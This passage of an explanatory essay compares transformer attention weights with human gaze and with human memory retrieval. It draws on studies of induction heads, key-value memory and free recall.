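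Researchers can also train a model to have humanlike attention. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, took a small language model for computer code and added two terms to its training objective, both of which rewarded last-layer attention that matched the share of time programmers had spent looking at each word. In three sets of eye-tracking data, the trained model's predictions correlated with real gaze 16% to 467% better than those of an earlier method. The input included the words that the programmers had fixated, so the model mostly had to predict how long they looked. This is a reasonable way to predict gaze, but when training rewards the resemblance directly, it is not evidence that the model uses those words as a programmer would.

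Even a perfect match between model attention and human gaze would have limited value. Gaze is an unreliable guide to what people took in, so an attention map that matched it would be just as hard to interpret.

Agreement between attention and human gaze is some evidence of which words a model uses if there are independent reasons to think that the model solves the task as people do. The agreement suggests that the highlighted words are relevant to the task, and a competent model probably uses many of the relevant words. Researchers would still need to remove the words to find out which ones it used.

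### The comparison, property by property

The correlations concern only where gaze and attention weights fall. The table compares how gaze works with how attention works in a standard transformer that keeps its whole cache.

| Property | Human gaze | Attention weights | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the task | People look at different things when their goal changes | Weights in some layers change with the instruction | Yes |
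| Need to select something | Open eyes always point somewhere | Each head's weights add up to 1 | Yes |
| Number of records | One gaze, with about three fixations a second | One set per head, or 1,024 sets in LLaMA-3.1-8B | No |
| Hidden selection | Covert attention can shift while the eyes stay still | A full record includes every link between positions, but one heatmap leaves most of them out | Partly |
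| Effect on the input | Objects far from the point of fixation stay blurred | Heads read vectors that the model has already computed | No |
| Capacity | People keep only part of what they see | The cache keeps an entry for every token | No |
| Forgetting | People lose memories or can't retrieve them | Entries stay until software deletes them | No |
| Interventions | Researchers can guide the eyes, but nobody can see a picture for the first time twice | Researchers can block one head and run the same input again | No |

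A gaze map shows where someone looked, but attention averaged over many heads may be highest at a token that none of the useful heads weighted heavily.

Covert attention, which shifts without an eye movement, has a partial counterpart in models. When a head reads "Lyon" from the hidden state at "car", its heatmap does not show that "Lyon" was selected, much as an eye tracker does not show a covert shift of attention. A researcher can look for the missing step in the model's other weights, whereas the eye tracker has no record of the person's covert attention.

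The most serious difference is the effect on the input. Looking is part of how a person gets information, while an attention head uses information the model already has. This suggests that attention weights may have a better human counterpart than fixations.

### Attention as memory retrieval

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the counterpart of model attention is memory retrieval. They treat a transformer's queries, keys and values as one version of a key-value memory, which separates what helps to find an item (the key) from the item's content (the value). Similarly, an entry in a book's index shows where to find a subject but doesn't explain it.

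They propose that human memory works similarly, with keys in and around the hippocampus and values in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. On this view, people forget mainly because they can't find a memory that is still stored. They cite an experiment by Berens and colleagues in which people learned where on a display each word belonged. Over time, people recalled fewer locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before. Other studies found that people could recover apparently lost memories when given a better cue.

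The keys could also explain why people often know that they know something without being able to recall it. People who can't answer a general-knowledge question can still predict, better than chance, whether they will recognise the answer. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the question matches a key but doesn't bring back the value. This can't happen in a transformer head, because it always adds up the values once it has computed the weights.

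There is good evidence that some forgetting is a failure of retrieval. The stronger claim, that people never lose anything they have stored, is much harder to test, because a memory that never comes back might be lost or just inaccessible. Experiments on attribute amnesia also show that people don't store everything they use. The proposed locations of the keys and values in the brain are also hypothetical, but the comparison between attention and retrieval doesn't depend on them.

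### Induction heads and human recall

Some researchers have compared particular attention heads with human recall. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, the head attends to "table" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

People who have studied a list of words and can recall them in any order do something similar. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list, and more often one that came after it than one that came before. An influential explanation, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, is that people store each word with a slowly changing mental context:

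$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word adds, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes and $\rho$ keeps the context's length at 1. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, $\rho$ is about 0.71. The latest word then contributes 0.7 to the context, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Recalling a word brings back its context, which is a good cue for nearby words in the list. If $\beta$ is 1, only the latest word remains in the context, and people would recite the list in order.

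Li, Benna and colleagues (2024, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*) fitted this model to attention scores (the values before softmax) in 12 language models. They gave each language model a random sequence of words twice and measured how much each head attended to words at different distances from the earlier occurrence. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the fit's average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were in a similar range to those for people.

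Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model. In most of the language models, this reduced the benefit of extra context more than removing random heads did. They caution that other heads may have compensated for the loss, and that the removed heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.

The resemblance is weaker in models' predictions. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle. They measured the probability each model assigned to each of the other words coming next, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders. People's recall would fall off gradually on both sides of the repeated word. Most of the models instead assigned a much higher probability to the word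 that had followed it in the list, and nearly equal probabilities to the rest. The basic version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word, and Llama showed almost no preference.

Removing induction heads reduced the peak. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the probability of the next word fell from 4.3% with one induction head removed to 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised it. So induction heads contribute to this kind of retrieval, but the result looks more like reciting a list than free recall.

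Softmax may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Suppose a head gives scores of 6 to the next word, 4 to the one after it and 3 to the one before. The scores fall off gradually, as in human recall, but softmax turns them into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The tasks also differ. People in these experiments can recall the words in any order, while a language model has to predict what comes next, and after a repeated word the best guess is usually whatever followed it last time.

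### Whether a retrieval cue is the better parallel

If attention is retrieval, the closest human parallel to a query is a retrieval cue, and a weight reflects how strongly one memory matches that cue compared with the others. This explains low weights better than the comparison with gaze does. Failing to recall a memory from one cue doesn't mean the memory is gone, because another cue may work. Likewise, a token that gets almost no weight from "Her" may get a high weight from the final "in".

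The parallel with human recall has limits. A person usually recalls one thing at a time, while a transformer runs many queries at once. Attention also helps form new memories as it retrieves existing ones. When a head at "car" reads "Lyon", it changes the hidden state at "car", and later layers store keys and values computed from that state.

The comparison with gaze is still useful because researchers can record gaze as a heatmap, whereas they can't record how strongly each of a person's memories responds to a cue. Gaze and attention heatmaps both show what was selected, and people misread both by assuming that whatever was selected was also understood. The radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for half a second, but they didn't report it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to all five rings of the altered Audi logo, but answered "4". In both cases, the heatmap would suggest that the observer had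 taken in the detail missing from the answer.
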